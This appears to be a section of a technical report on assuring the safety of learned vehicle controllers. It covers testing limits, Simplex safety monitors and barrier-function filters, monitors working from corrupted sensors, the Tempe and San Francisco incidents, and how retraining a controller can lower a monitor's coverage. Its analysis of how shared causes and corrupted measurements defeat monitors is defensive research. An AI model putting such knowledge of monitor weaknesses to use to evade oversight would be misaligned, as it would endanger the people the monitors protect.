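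Butler and Finelli argued in this way that testing cannot prove conventional software to be extremely reliable. With a learned controller, the test conditions must also match those in service. Three billion hours of testing in the dry city would reveal little about how the controller handles snow, which accounts for only one in 1,000 obstacles there.

Testing rare conditions more heavily only partly reduces the testing required. If snow makes up 0.1 percent of operating hours, 3 million failure-free hours in snow are enough to limit its contribution to the overall failure rate to one in a billion per hour. But ordinary conditions make up the other 99.9 percent, so they still require about 3 billion failure-free hours unless other evidence rules out a failure.

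Dividing the claim between the controller and the safety layer can run into the same limit. Suppose the controller may create danger once in 100,000 hours and the safety layer may fail on 1 in 10,000 of those occasions. The controller needs only 300,000 hours of testing, but the safety layer needs about 30,000 dangerous situations without a failure. If the controller creates one every 100,000 hours, collecting them takes

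30,000 × 100,000 = 3 billion hours

Engineers can save this time by creating the situations deliberately, but they then have to show that these resemble the controller's real mistakes.

### What prior evidence can add

Bayesian statistics lets an analyst combine a test with earlier evidence. In the simplest version, the earlier evidence is worth m hours of failure-free testing, and the upper bound becomes

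λ = 3 / (m + n)

Shortening the test from 3 billion hours to 3 million requires earlier evidence equivalent to 2.997 billion hours of testing, which is nearly all the evidence needed for the claim. Simulator hours count fully only if the simulator reproduces the situations in which the real controller fails, and rare situations are the hardest to reproduce.

The prior can also include confidence that the controller has no dangerous flaw. For example, engineers might be 90 percent confident of this before a 50,000-hour test, which the controller then completes without a failure.

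| Failure rate if the flaw exists | Probability of a flaw before the test | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 10% | 0.07% |
| 1 in a million hours | 10% | 9.6% |

The test nearly rules out the first flaw but barely affects the second, so the expected failure rate is still about 1 in 10 million per hour. That is roughly 100 times the target of 1 in a billion, and only stronger evidence for the original 90 percent would reduce it much.

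Mathematical proof can provide evidence about failure for a small network with few inputs, but it is not yet practical for perception. The National Academies report that researchers test their verification methods mainly on small image collections, and that these methods are orders of magnitude behind current perception models. Many proofs also cover only slight changes to an image's pixels, whereas real changes such as new weather are difficult to define mathematically.

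### Risk assessment for general AI systems

Some researchers have concluded that PRA must change. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) modifies it for general-purpose AI systems, which can perform many tasks and use other software. Assessors still search systematically for hazards, trace paths from cause to harm, and estimate likelihood and severity, but they must also record the assumptions behind every estimate.

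In this method, assessors start from the system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. They don't calculate its failure probability from the failure rates of its parts, because a neural network has no parts with known failure rates comparable to a power grid's generators, lines and breakers. They also trace the consequences into society, well beyond the boundary of an ordinary plant PRA.

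Wisakanto and colleagues also replace precise probabilities with broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. This is more honest when data are scarce, but the bands widen when an analyst multiplies them. If a controller creates danger once every 10,000 to 100,000 hours, and the safety layer fails in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of those cases, the accident rate is between one per 100 million hours and one per million hours.

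Their second reason for changing PRA is that a general AI system may fail in new ways or change through fine-tuning. This reason applies less to a steering network with fixed parameters. For such a controller, an analyst can keep the ordinary fault tree and treat the whole network as one component, with a separate failure rate for each operating condition.

Valiaveedu's paper addresses dependence more directly by proposing to treat AI as a dependent failure mode, unlike existing methods that assume independence. The main reason it gives is that a flaw in the data or the model can affect every function that relies on it, however good the individual subsystems are. For example, if a ship's AI misidentifies an iceberg as floating debris, the ship may speed up when it should turn away. If the collision alarm uses the same model, it may not sound.

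In a fault tree, failure of the shared model would appear as one event that disables both navigation and the alarm, and would be a minimal cut set by itself. This is a sensible default until tests show otherwise. But Valiaveedu gives no formula for the dependence and no measurements, so analysts still have to choose between assuming complete dependence and estimating a partial one.

### What current standards and guidance provide

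*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, concludes that developers cannot show that AI meets conventional good practice and need other safety arguments. Standards bodies and regulators have begun to describe what those arguments might contain.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), is the most general attempt. It classifies AI technology by whether it could comply with existing safety standards, and uses of AI by their effect on the system. Its suggested protections include supervision within safe limits, switching to another system, redundancy and diversity. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, although Ladkin notes that courts may still treat such documents as a guide to the profession's practice.

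Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will include requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project page, describes part 1 as covering AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a development tool. The vehicle with a simple lidar rule is an example of the second. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes part 2 as guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists part 3, which will give examples, as a committee draft.

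ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), directly addresses AI in road vehicles. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* that the specification does more than add AI to a conventional approach. ISO (2026) has since listed proposals for two new parts, one on definitions and one on general requirements.

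UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, relies on a safety case, a structured argument that supports each safety claim with evidence and reasoning. It also calls for indicators that show when a claim no longer holds in service. These indicators suit learned controllers because their failure rates can change with operating conditions, but the public may already have been exposed to the risk by the time an indicator changes.

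The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and concentrates on how developers manage the data and the learning process. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, but not controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The joint principles of the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators classify uses of AI by the consequences of failure and the degree of autonomy.

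| Document | Type | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, advice only | Published in January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Technical specification in three parts | Comment period for the part 3 draft closed in April 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification | First edition in December 2024; new parts proposed in February 2026 |
| UL 4600 | Standard | Third edition in 2023 |
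| European aviation guidance | Concept paper | Second issue in 2024; formal proposal in November 2025 |
| Joint nuclear principles | Non-binding principles | Published in September 2024 |

### Ladkin's objection to TR 5469

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 describes the wrong kind of system for adaptive control. The report divides AI into a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which draws conclusions from that knowledge. According to TR 5469, "the algorithm itself does not play a functional safety role", and engineers can often handle its integrity with the methods of IEC 61508.

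In Ladkin's diagram of an adaptive controller, the model represents the state of the vehicle and its surroundings, and the controller takes the place of the algorithm. The controller contains the neural network and issues the actuator commands. A wrong command can cause harm directly, so the controller plays a safety role. Ladkin recalls in *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review* (2022) that he objected to an early draft on similar grounds in April 2021.

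The objection depends partly on how "model" and "algorithm" are defined. If "model" means the trained network and "algorithm" means the ordinary code that runs it, TR 5469's description fits a fixed learned controller fairly well. But the report defines neither term, so a developer could classify the controller as an algorithm and apply methods not meant for it. Ladkin also thinks the report's example of an output, a prediction, cannot be reconciled with actuator commands. This point is weaker because he acknowledges that prediction is only one example.

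A controller that keeps learning in service is not easy to assess under either reading. TR 5469 warns that such a controller moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. Ladkin concludes that any protection must act between the controller and the actuators, where a designer who assumes the worst command would also put it. Part 1 of TS 22440 will include requirements on terminology, so it could define both terms.

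## How does a safety layer work, and what can defeat it together with the controller?

A designer who assumes that a learned controller may issue any command needs a layer between the controller and the actuators that can block dangerous ones. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered for conventional control software. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still use it to protect a vehicle or robot in operation.

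Simplex pairs the learned controller with a backup controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify. Several times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the command could take the system before the next check, and determines whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe from there.
3. If it could, the switch passes the command to the actuators. If not, the backup controller takes over.

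Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup controller, and do not have to prove anything about the learned controller. Those three components are easier to analyse because they are simpler, as is a simple second shutdown channel.

### The switching condition

The condition uses two sets of states, where a state is everything needed to predict the motion, such as position and speed. The safe set S contains every state that is not an accident. The recoverable set R contains the states from which the backup controller can keep the system in S from then on. If the monitor checks every T seconds, it accepts a command u in state x only if

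Reach(x, u, T) ⊆ R

where Reach(x, u, T) is the set of all states that the system could pass through in the next T seconds under that command.

The guarantee follows by induction. The system starts in R. If the safety layer accepts a command, the system will be in R at the next check. If it rejects the command, the backup controller keeps the system in R. The system therefore never leaves S, however badly the learned controller behaves.

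Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, calls confusing S with R a common error. A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s and 10 metres from a wall is still in S, but if it needs 25 metres to stop, it is no longer in R. A monitor that switches only at the edge of S therefore acts too late. Some monitors do not check the proposed command and instead switch when the state leaves a trigger set, a smaller region inside R that allows for delays.

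### A braking-distance example

Suppose the vehicle travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor checks every 0.3 seconds, and the backup controller brakes with a guaranteed deceleration of 8 m/s². If the learned controller proposes an acceleration a, the vehicle covers some distance before the next check and must then be able to stop from its new speed. With v for the current speed, b for the guaranteed deceleration and d for the distance to the obstacle, the monitor accepts the command only if

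d > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

| Proposed command | Distance before the next check | Braking distance after it | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 6.1 m | 26.5 m | 32.6 m |
| Keep the same speed | 6.0 m | 25.0 m | 31.0 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 5.9 m | 23.5 m | 29.4 m |
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 5.6 m | 19.4 m | 25.0 m |

If the obstacle is 32 metres away, the monitor rejects the acceleration but allows the vehicle to keep its speed. At the next check the obstacle is 26 metres away, and the monitor no longer accepts constant speed or gentle braking. The backup controller brakes fully and stops the vehicle with 1 metre to spare.

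*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves a similar condition for a car that follows another on a straight lane. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. The car in front may brake as hard as it can at any moment. If it also travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres, so the car behind can keep its speed only if the gap is more than 31 − 20 = 11 metres. The proof holds for a trip of any length, and the reaction time and braking force may vary within fixed bounds. The calculation must use the weakest braking the following car might have and the strongest the leading car might have.

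Full braking is often harsher than the situation needs. Many learned controllers assign a probability to each possible action, and a method called shielding chooses the most likely action that passes the check. Suppose the network gives 60 percent to accelerating, 30 percent to keeping the same speed and 10 percent to braking. With the obstacle 32 metres away, a basic switch would reject the acceleration and brake fully, while a shield would keep the same speed.

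### Filters that alter commands

A command filter corrects the learned controller continuously. It passes on the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies a safety inequality. The inequality uses a control barrier function B, which is negative in every unsafe state and zero or positive in the states where the filter is meant to keep the system. In its simplest form, it is

dB/dt ≥ −αB

where α is a positive constant. Far from danger B is large, so the inequality lets it fall quickly. Where B reaches zero, it may not fall any further. A system that starts with B above zero and always satisfies the inequality therefore never enters an unsafe state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give a more general version, in which any strictly increasing function of B that is zero at B = 0 can replace αB.

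Suppose the vehicle must stay at least 5 metres from the obstacle, and that the controller sets the speed directly. Then B = d − 5, and B falls at the vehicle's speed, so the inequality becomes

v ≤ α(d − 5)

With α = 0.4 per second, the speed limit is 20 m/s at 55 metres from the obstacle, 10 m/s at 30 metres and zero at 5 metres. If the controller commands 15 m/s at 30 metres, the filter reduces this to 10 m/s. A switch with the same 5-metre margin would intervene later and more sharply, letting the vehicle continue at 20 m/s until it was about 36 metres away and then braking fully.

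A real vehicle cannot change its speed instantly. To follow the falling limit, it must decelerate at αv, which at 20 m/s is 8 m/s², exactly the deceleration the brakes are guaranteed to provide. With α = 0.5, the vehicle would need 10 m/s² at that speed and could overshoot the limit. A filter therefore depends on the brakes as much as a switch does.

### What the guarantee assumes

Simplex and command filters both assume a correct model of the dynamics, accurate state estimates, working actuators, enough time and a safe state to reach. If one cause breaks any of these assumptions and also makes the learned controller err, the safety layer may fail when it is needed. The table gives an example for each assumption.

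| Assumption | In the vehicle | Cause that can defeat both the controller and the safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model of the dynamics | The tyres grip well enough to slow the vehicle at 8 m/s² | On ice, the controller drives too fast and the monitor underestimates the stopping distance |
| Accurate state estimates | The monitor has the true speed and distance | A shared speed sensor reads too low |
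| Working actuators | The brakes respond to commands | A brake fluid leak disables both ordinary and emergency braking |
| Enough time | The monitor finishes its check before the next one is due | A shared processor overheats and slows both programs |
| A safe state to reach | Stopping ends the danger | A power cut darkens the traffic lights, the controller cannot decide how to proceed, and a stopped vehicle blocks the junction |

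Ice can reduce the available deceleration to 2 m/s², so that a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s needs 100 metres to brake to a stop. A monitor that still assumes 8 m/s² would start braking 25 metres from the obstacle, and the vehicle would hit it at about 17 m/s. The designer could always assume icy roads, but then the vehicle would need 106 metres of clear road to keep its speed even on a dry day. The monitor could instead estimate the grip, but it would then also depend on that estimate.

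The model can also be wrong about software. Prebet and colleagues found that the simulator supplied for their case study did not match its written specification. The "brake" action was specified to always slow a moving car, but in the simulator's default configuration it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore accelerate to 15 m/s when given the "brake" command. Even a monitor with a correct proof would have accepted this command as braking.

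Even when the actuators work, the backup controller may not be strong enough. Al-Eryani requires it to have more control authority than the learned controller, since it may have to undo what the learned controller did. In a simulated mobile phone network, the safety layer kept the load within limits when one cell received up to 2 extra sessions per period, but not when it received 5. The monitor had correct measurements and switched correctly, but the backup controller could not shed load fast enough.

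Researchers often train a neural network to serve as the barrier function, and must then verify that it satisfies the required conditions. Checking a six-dimensional system on a grid with 100 points per dimension would mean checking 10¹² points. Henzinger and colleagues use a monitor that checks only the states the system could reach soon. If the monitor observes the system every ε seconds and the emergency response takes h seconds, it must check the next 2ε + h seconds of possible motion in less than ε seconds. This timing can be tight. If a vehicle takes 2.5 seconds to stop and the monitor observes it every 0.1 seconds, the monitor must check 2.7 seconds of motion in less than 0.1 seconds.

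The proof shows that an accident cannot happen while every assumption holds. It follows that

P(accident) ≤ P(the controller creates danger and an assumption is false)

The right-hand side is the probability of a joint failure. If ice causes both the danger and the false assumption, multiplying their average rates understates this probability, as it did for snow in the Bayesian network example. The proof is still valuable because it reduces the question from everything a neural network might do to a short list of conditions. Zheng and colleagues recommend specifying such assumptions explicitly for each component, including sensor quality and response time, and having the component report an "unknown" or degraded status when one no longer holds. This warning can prevent a broken assumption from remaining a latent failure, as long as the vehicle can still respond safely.

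### Letting the safety layer use learned outputs

Designers usually keep learned outputs out of the safety layer, so that an error in those outputs cannot defeat both the controller and the safety layer. This separation makes some safety layers very cautious. In Perception Simplex, a conventional lidar program detects obstacles that the learned system misses, and stops the vehicle. A geometric calculation shows that the program will detect any obstacle whose height is at least kx + c, where x is the obstacle's distance and k and c depend on the sensor and the program.

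The distance at which detection is certain limits how fast the vehicle can go and still be guaranteed to stop in time. With invented values of k = 0.02 and c = 0.1 metres, the program is certain to detect an obstacle 0.9 metres tall from 40 metres away, but one 0.5 metres tall only from 20 metres. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the highest safe speed is 23 m/s for the taller obstacle and about 16 m/s for the shorter one.

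Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may stop the vehicle for an obstacle beside its path. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the learned system's lane detection. The layer then brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores obstacles farther to the side.

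Bansal and colleagues prove that this preserves the original guarantee under an independence condition. In their graph, an arrow from one function to another means that faults in the first can spread to the second. The safety layer may use a learned output only if no path of arrows, in either direction, connects the function that produces it with the function that the safety layer protects. Lane detection and obstacle detection meet this condition if neither uses the other's output. An image-processing step that feeds the obstacle detector fails it, because a fault in that step could make both the detector and the safety layer miss a truck. The condition also excludes functions that use the obstacle detector's output, such as the route planner, because feeding their results back would create a loop that the proof does not cover.

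The original guarantee, that a failure of obstacle detection alone cannot cause unsafe behaviour, does not cover cases where lane detection also fails. For these cases, let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault directly causes unsafe behaviour, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle causes it if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault also misleads the safety layer. The last column uses invented values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 for f₁, f₂ and f₃.

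| Design | Probability of unsafe behaviour when both functions fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 90% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 60% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 50% |

How much this matters depends on how often lane and obstacle detection fail together. The independence condition does not determine that rate, because two functions can have no path between them and still share a cause of failure. In the driving model that Bansal and colleagues used, one learned system performs both functions from the same camera and lidar data. Snow could hide both the lane markings and a white van. The proof assumes that lane detection works, so it remains correct, but it does not justify multiplying the two failure rates to estimate how often both functions fail.

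Bansal and colleagues defend the assumption by comparing lane detection to brakes, which every Simplex design also relies on. They add that a vehicle with faulty lane detection would be dangerous anyway. The second argument is stronger, but it does not cover every case. Misplacing a lane boundary 40 metres ahead may be harmless on an empty road, but if a truck is parked there, the same error could make the system treat the truck as being in the neighbouring lane, and the safety layer would only release the throttle.

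The simulations show why a designer might accept the extra risk. The researchers made the learned controller ignore a parked obstacle by replaying commands they had recorded on an empty road. They ran each design ten times in each situation.

| Design | Runs with a collision, obstacle in the same lane | Routes completed, obstacle in a neighbouring lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
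| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The tests took place in clear daylight with no other traffic. They assumed stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection, so they measured the benefit of sharing lane information but not the harm a lane error could cause.

The safety layer can also send data about a missed obstacle back to the learned planner and request a new plan. The layer executes the new plan only if the plan passes the same check, so this link does not weaken the guarantee. In a separate simulation, the vehicle completed 29 of 39 routes with this link. The link worked when the planner began to change lanes before the vehicle reached the braking zone.

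### Deciding from corrupted measurements

A switching condition is useful only if the monitor can determine whether the system satisfies it. Al-Eryani asks when this is possible if up to q measurement channels may be wrong by any amount. Here, a measurement channel is a single stream of readings, not a complete path from sensing to action. The monitor is given the limit q but not the identity of the corrupted channels.

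Al-Eryani assumes that the other measurements contain no noise and that the monitor may interrupt the learned controller only after the system has left its trigger set. Al-Eryani proves that the monitor can then guarantee safety if and only if, whichever 2q channels are removed, the rest still determine the safety-relevant quantity. The "only if" part also assumes that the learned controller can drive the system into the states that the monitor cannot distinguish.

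For example, suppose several sensors measure the distance to an obstacle and one of them may be wrong. If there are only two and they read 20 and 60 metres, the monitor cannot determine which is correct. With three, at least two agree on the true distance. Removing any two of the three still leaves one, so the condition holds for q = 1. Tolerating two wrong sensors would require five in total.

The monitor only needs to detect whether the system is approaching danger, not determine its complete state. In a model of a mobile network with six cells, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel if it had to protect every cell separately, two if only one cell mattered for safety, and three if the safety limit applied to the total load.

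Channels that cannot be corrupted help even more. If they alone determine the state, the monitor does not need the others. Adding a third trusted counter to the network model achieved this, so the monitor could tolerate the corruption of all six remaining channels. A monitor that reads only messages from the learned agents it supervises cannot tolerate any corruption, because the messages may agree with one another and still be wrong. Majority votes among models have the same problem.

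If the condition fails, the monitor can still preserve safety by switching to the backup controller whenever any state consistent with the measurements would be dangerous. In the example with two conflicting sensors, it would act as if the obstacle were 20 metres away. The backup controller may therefore take over when nothing is wrong. Noise has a similar effect. If each correct distance sensor may be off by 1 metre, two distances that fit the same readings can differ by up to 2 metres, so a monitor that must brake at 36 metres may have to brake at 38.

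The proof allows any error, so it covers a dirty lens as well as deliberate interference. But q is the number of corrupted channels, not the number of causes. If fog degrades all three distance sensors, q is 3, and a three-sensor design fails the condition because of a single event. A designer using the result should therefore first work out how many channels the worst shared cause could corrupt.

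The result comes from a simplified, linear model with a fixed set of corrupted channels, and the calculation is sensitive to small errors in that model. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from simulated data with an error of about 0.14 percent, a yes-or-no test gave three as the number of corrupted channels the network could tolerate, although the true number was one. He recommends requiring a minimum margin, because a quantity that the channels only barely determine would be lost in real measurement noise.

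### Emergency braking in the Tempe crash

The Uber test vehicle that killed a woman in Tempe had several possible layers of protection, but none was effective when the automated system failed. According to the NTSB's investigation report, the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s). The vehicle was then more than 100 metres from her, compared with the 31 metres needed in the braking example. But the system did not predict her path correctly or slow down for her.

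The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, which was too late for its brakes to prevent it. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking when this would only make a crash less severe, so it relied on the human operator to act. Braking could still have reduced the impact speed. With the reaction time and deceleration from the earlier example, a vehicle travelling at 18 m/s with 1.2 seconds left would hit the obstacle at about 8 m/s. The Uber vehicle struck her at 39 mph (17 m/s).

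Volvo's separate braking system switched off whenever Uber's system drove. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before the crash. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. Uber had removed the second operator from its test vehicles and rarely checked recordings of how operators behaved.

Multiplying the failure rates of Uber's system, Volvo's braking and the operator would have badly underestimated the risk of all three failing together, because they were not independent. Switching on the automated system switched off Volvo's braking, so that layer had zero coverage in automated driving, however well it worked for human drivers. The operator was not independent either, because supervising a system that usually drives correctly gives a person little to do. The NTSB also found that removing the second operator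 increased the demands on the one who remained. A safety layer therefore has to be tested in the same operating mode as the failures it is meant to catch.

A Simplex monitor with a simple obstacle rule might not have prevented the crash, because the woman was crossing the road. The Synergistic Simplex guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the vehicle, but Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic as an open problem.

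### Remote assistance in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the robotaxi company's own account, attributes the resulting gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to the account, as quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage produced "a concentrated spike in these requests". Some replies were late, and the vehicles waiting for them added to the congestion.

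Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains that Waymo's "fleet response" staff respond to requests from the driving software in particular situations. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty in one vehicle, but all the vehicles rely on the same staff, and the power cut caused many of them to send requests at once.

Suppose, with invented figures, that ten agents can each answer two requests a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. A fleet of 500 vehicles normally sends 600 requests an hour, so replies are quick. If the vehicles sent requests independently, the total would vary by a few dozen from hour to hour and would practically never reach 2,000. A power cut can raise it to 2,000 an hour while the traffic lights are out. After the first hour, 800 requests are waiting and a new one has to wait 40 minutes, although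 nothing has failed in any vehicle or at any agent's desk.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That distinction helps decide who should fix the problem, but a risk analysis has to include both the cars and the support they depend on. In a fault tree for the fleet, the power cut is a single event that both creates the difficult junctions and overloads the people who help with them.

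The power cut also weakened the assumption that stopping is safe. Koopman noted that automated vehicles generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure. One stopped taxi is an inconvenience, but many can block a street. The Stanford commentary observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and argued that clearing the gridlock might require moving vehicles in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each vehicle separately. Congestion is less serious than a collision, but it can delay an ambulance or fire engine.

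Waymo said it would update its software to handle power cuts better, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). If vehicles ask for fewer confirmations, staff have less work but also check fewer of the software's decisions at dark junctions. Hiring more staff would keep those checks but would only raise the number of requests the service can handle at once. A response that needs no reply, such as pulling out of the traffic lane before stopping, would reduce the vehicles' dependence on staff, at least where there is space at the kerb.

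## Does a safety layer stay effective when the controller is retrained?

Developers of automated vehicles retrain the learned controller on data from their fleets, often without changing the safety layer. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) gives the example of perception software that may need retraining because pedestrians start wearing masks in a pandemic. It suggests letting such software keep learning while a safety supervisor monitors for violations and switches to a fail-safe mode when necessary. This plan depends on the supervisor working as well with the new controller as it did with the old one.

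### The argument for measuring coverage once

The usual argument multiplies two numbers that engineers measure separately:

accident rate = rate of dangerous situations × (1 − coverage)

Suppose a controller creates 100 dangerous situations per million kilometres and the monitor prevents an accident in 94.1 percent of them, leaving 5.9 accidents. Engineers retrain the controller, test it without the monitor and find that it now creates only 20 dangerous situations over the same distance. If the monitor's coverage is still 94.1 percent, the accident rate has fallen to about 1.2 per million kilometres, and the engineers don't have to test the monitor again.

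*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) calls this solution "illusory", although it is attractive because two moderate numbers take much less testing to establish than one very small one. The equation is correct when both numbers come from the same controller, but here the coverage comes from the old controller and the rate of dangerous situations from the new one.

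### Why coverage changes with the controller

Coverage is an average over the dangerous situations that a particular controller creates. If the controller creates situations of type i at rate rᵢ, and the monitor prevents an accident in a fraction cᵢ of them, then

coverage = (r₁c₁ + r₂c₂ + …) / (r₁ + r₂ + …)

Retraining changes the rates, so it can change the average even if every cᵢ stays the same. In the next table, which uses invented figures, the monitor prevents 99 percent of collisions with stopped vehicles but only 50 percent of those with crossing pedestrians.

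| Per million kilometres | Old controller | Retrained, version A | Retrained, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations with stopped vehicles | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Dangerous situations with crossing pedestrians | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Coverage | 94.1% | 74.5% | 69.6% |
| Accidents predicted from the old coverage | 5.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Actual accidents | 5.9 | 5.1 | 7.6 |

Version A creates a fifth as many dangerous situations as the old controller, but the vehicle has only 14 percent fewer accidents, because most of the improvement came in situations that the monitor already handled. Version B is also much safer than the old controller without the monitor, but it has more accidents than the old controller when both use the monitor, because it is slightly worse with pedestrians.

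Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, worked out the general theory for programs whose output a second program checks. They extended Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs and found that the checker's coverage cannot be defined without specifying the program it checks, or a distribution of such programs. In principle, a change to that program can move coverage to any value between 0 and 1. They also found that a correction that fixes some failures and adds none can never make the system worse. Version A meets this condition if the old controller also got the same 10 pedestrian situations wrong. But retraining adjusts parameters throughout a network, so engineers cannot inspect the change to confirm that it added no failures.

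*Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2010) makes an argument for a simple channel that is possibly perfect. Retraining the controller would not affect this argument, because the chance that the simple channel is faulty does not depend on the complex channel, which here is the controller. But the argument does not help with a monitor that engineers already know misses half of the crossing pedestrians.

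### The Terrosi experiment

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether coverage falls in this way. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to drive a car in the CARLA simulator, and saved five versions of the controller at successive stages of training. The monitor was a conventional program that compared two consecutive lidar scans to track objects and estimate their relative speed. It braked if an object ahead came within the braking distance.

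Each controller drove the same 2,400 scenarios, one for every combination of 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random seeds. Each route had a different starting point and passed through 15 other locations. The default traffic level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other three doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

The researchers let the controller drive without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination, and recorded its commands. They then replayed the trip with the monitor running, but allowed it to brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. If the monitor had been fully active throughout the trip, a false alarm might have slowed the car early and prevented the dangerous situation from arising. Coverage was the fraction of crashes that the monitor prevented in these replays.

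The controller improved between checkpoints 2 and 5, but coverage fell at every level of traffic.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, checkpoint 2 → 5 | Coverage, checkpoint 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with the monitor, checkpoint 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
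| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Averaged over the four levels, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. Combining the new controller's crash rate with the monitor's old coverage would have given a prediction of 0.107, which is 39 percent too low. The monitor still prevented more than half of the crashes that controller 5 would have caused, so it was worth keeping.

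With the monitor, controller 1 averaged 0.256 crashes per kilometre, more than any later version, so training did not make the vehicle steadily more dangerous. Controller 2 was the safest of the five with the monitor at every level of traffic, but someone who chose by testing them without it would have picked controller 5.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

The fall in coverage is too large to be chance. Each controller made 600 trips at each level of traffic. If nearly all of them ended in a crash, as seems likely from the high crash rates, the standard error of each coverage figure is about 2 percentage points, whereas coverage fell by 14 to 19 points. The increase in crashes with the monitor is less certain. Terrosi and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the 4 percent rise in default traffic could easily be chance, although crashes also rose at the other three levels.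 All five controllers came from a single training run, so another run might show a different pattern.

Even the best controller in the study crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in default traffic, and Terrosi and colleagues warn against applying their figures to real vehicles. A well-trained controller makes far fewer mistakes, and nobody knows whether those would be harder or easier for a monitor to catch. The study also tested only one monitor.

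The replays could not show accidents that the monitor itself might cause, such as a rear-end collision after hard braking. False alarms were frequent, occurring in 0.4 to 1 percent of simulation steps. At ten steps per second, that is one every 10 to 25 seconds if they were evenly spread. A controller that learns bold but safe manoeuvres could trigger more false alarms, which is another way a better controller could make the vehicle less safe.

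Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that these "nasty surprises" can happen, and make no claim about how common they are. They found no earlier study of the question, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since with a more mature controller. Still, one example is enough to refute a safety argument that depends on coverage always staying constant.

### Safety layers with a proof

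A safety layer's coverage should not depend on the controller if a proof covers every command the controller might issue, as it does for the shields that *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) surveys. Retraining does not invalidate such a proof, but it can change how often the vehicle relies on the proof's assumptions. For example, a retrained controller that drives faster in the rain needs emergency braking more often on roads where the assumed grip may be wrong.

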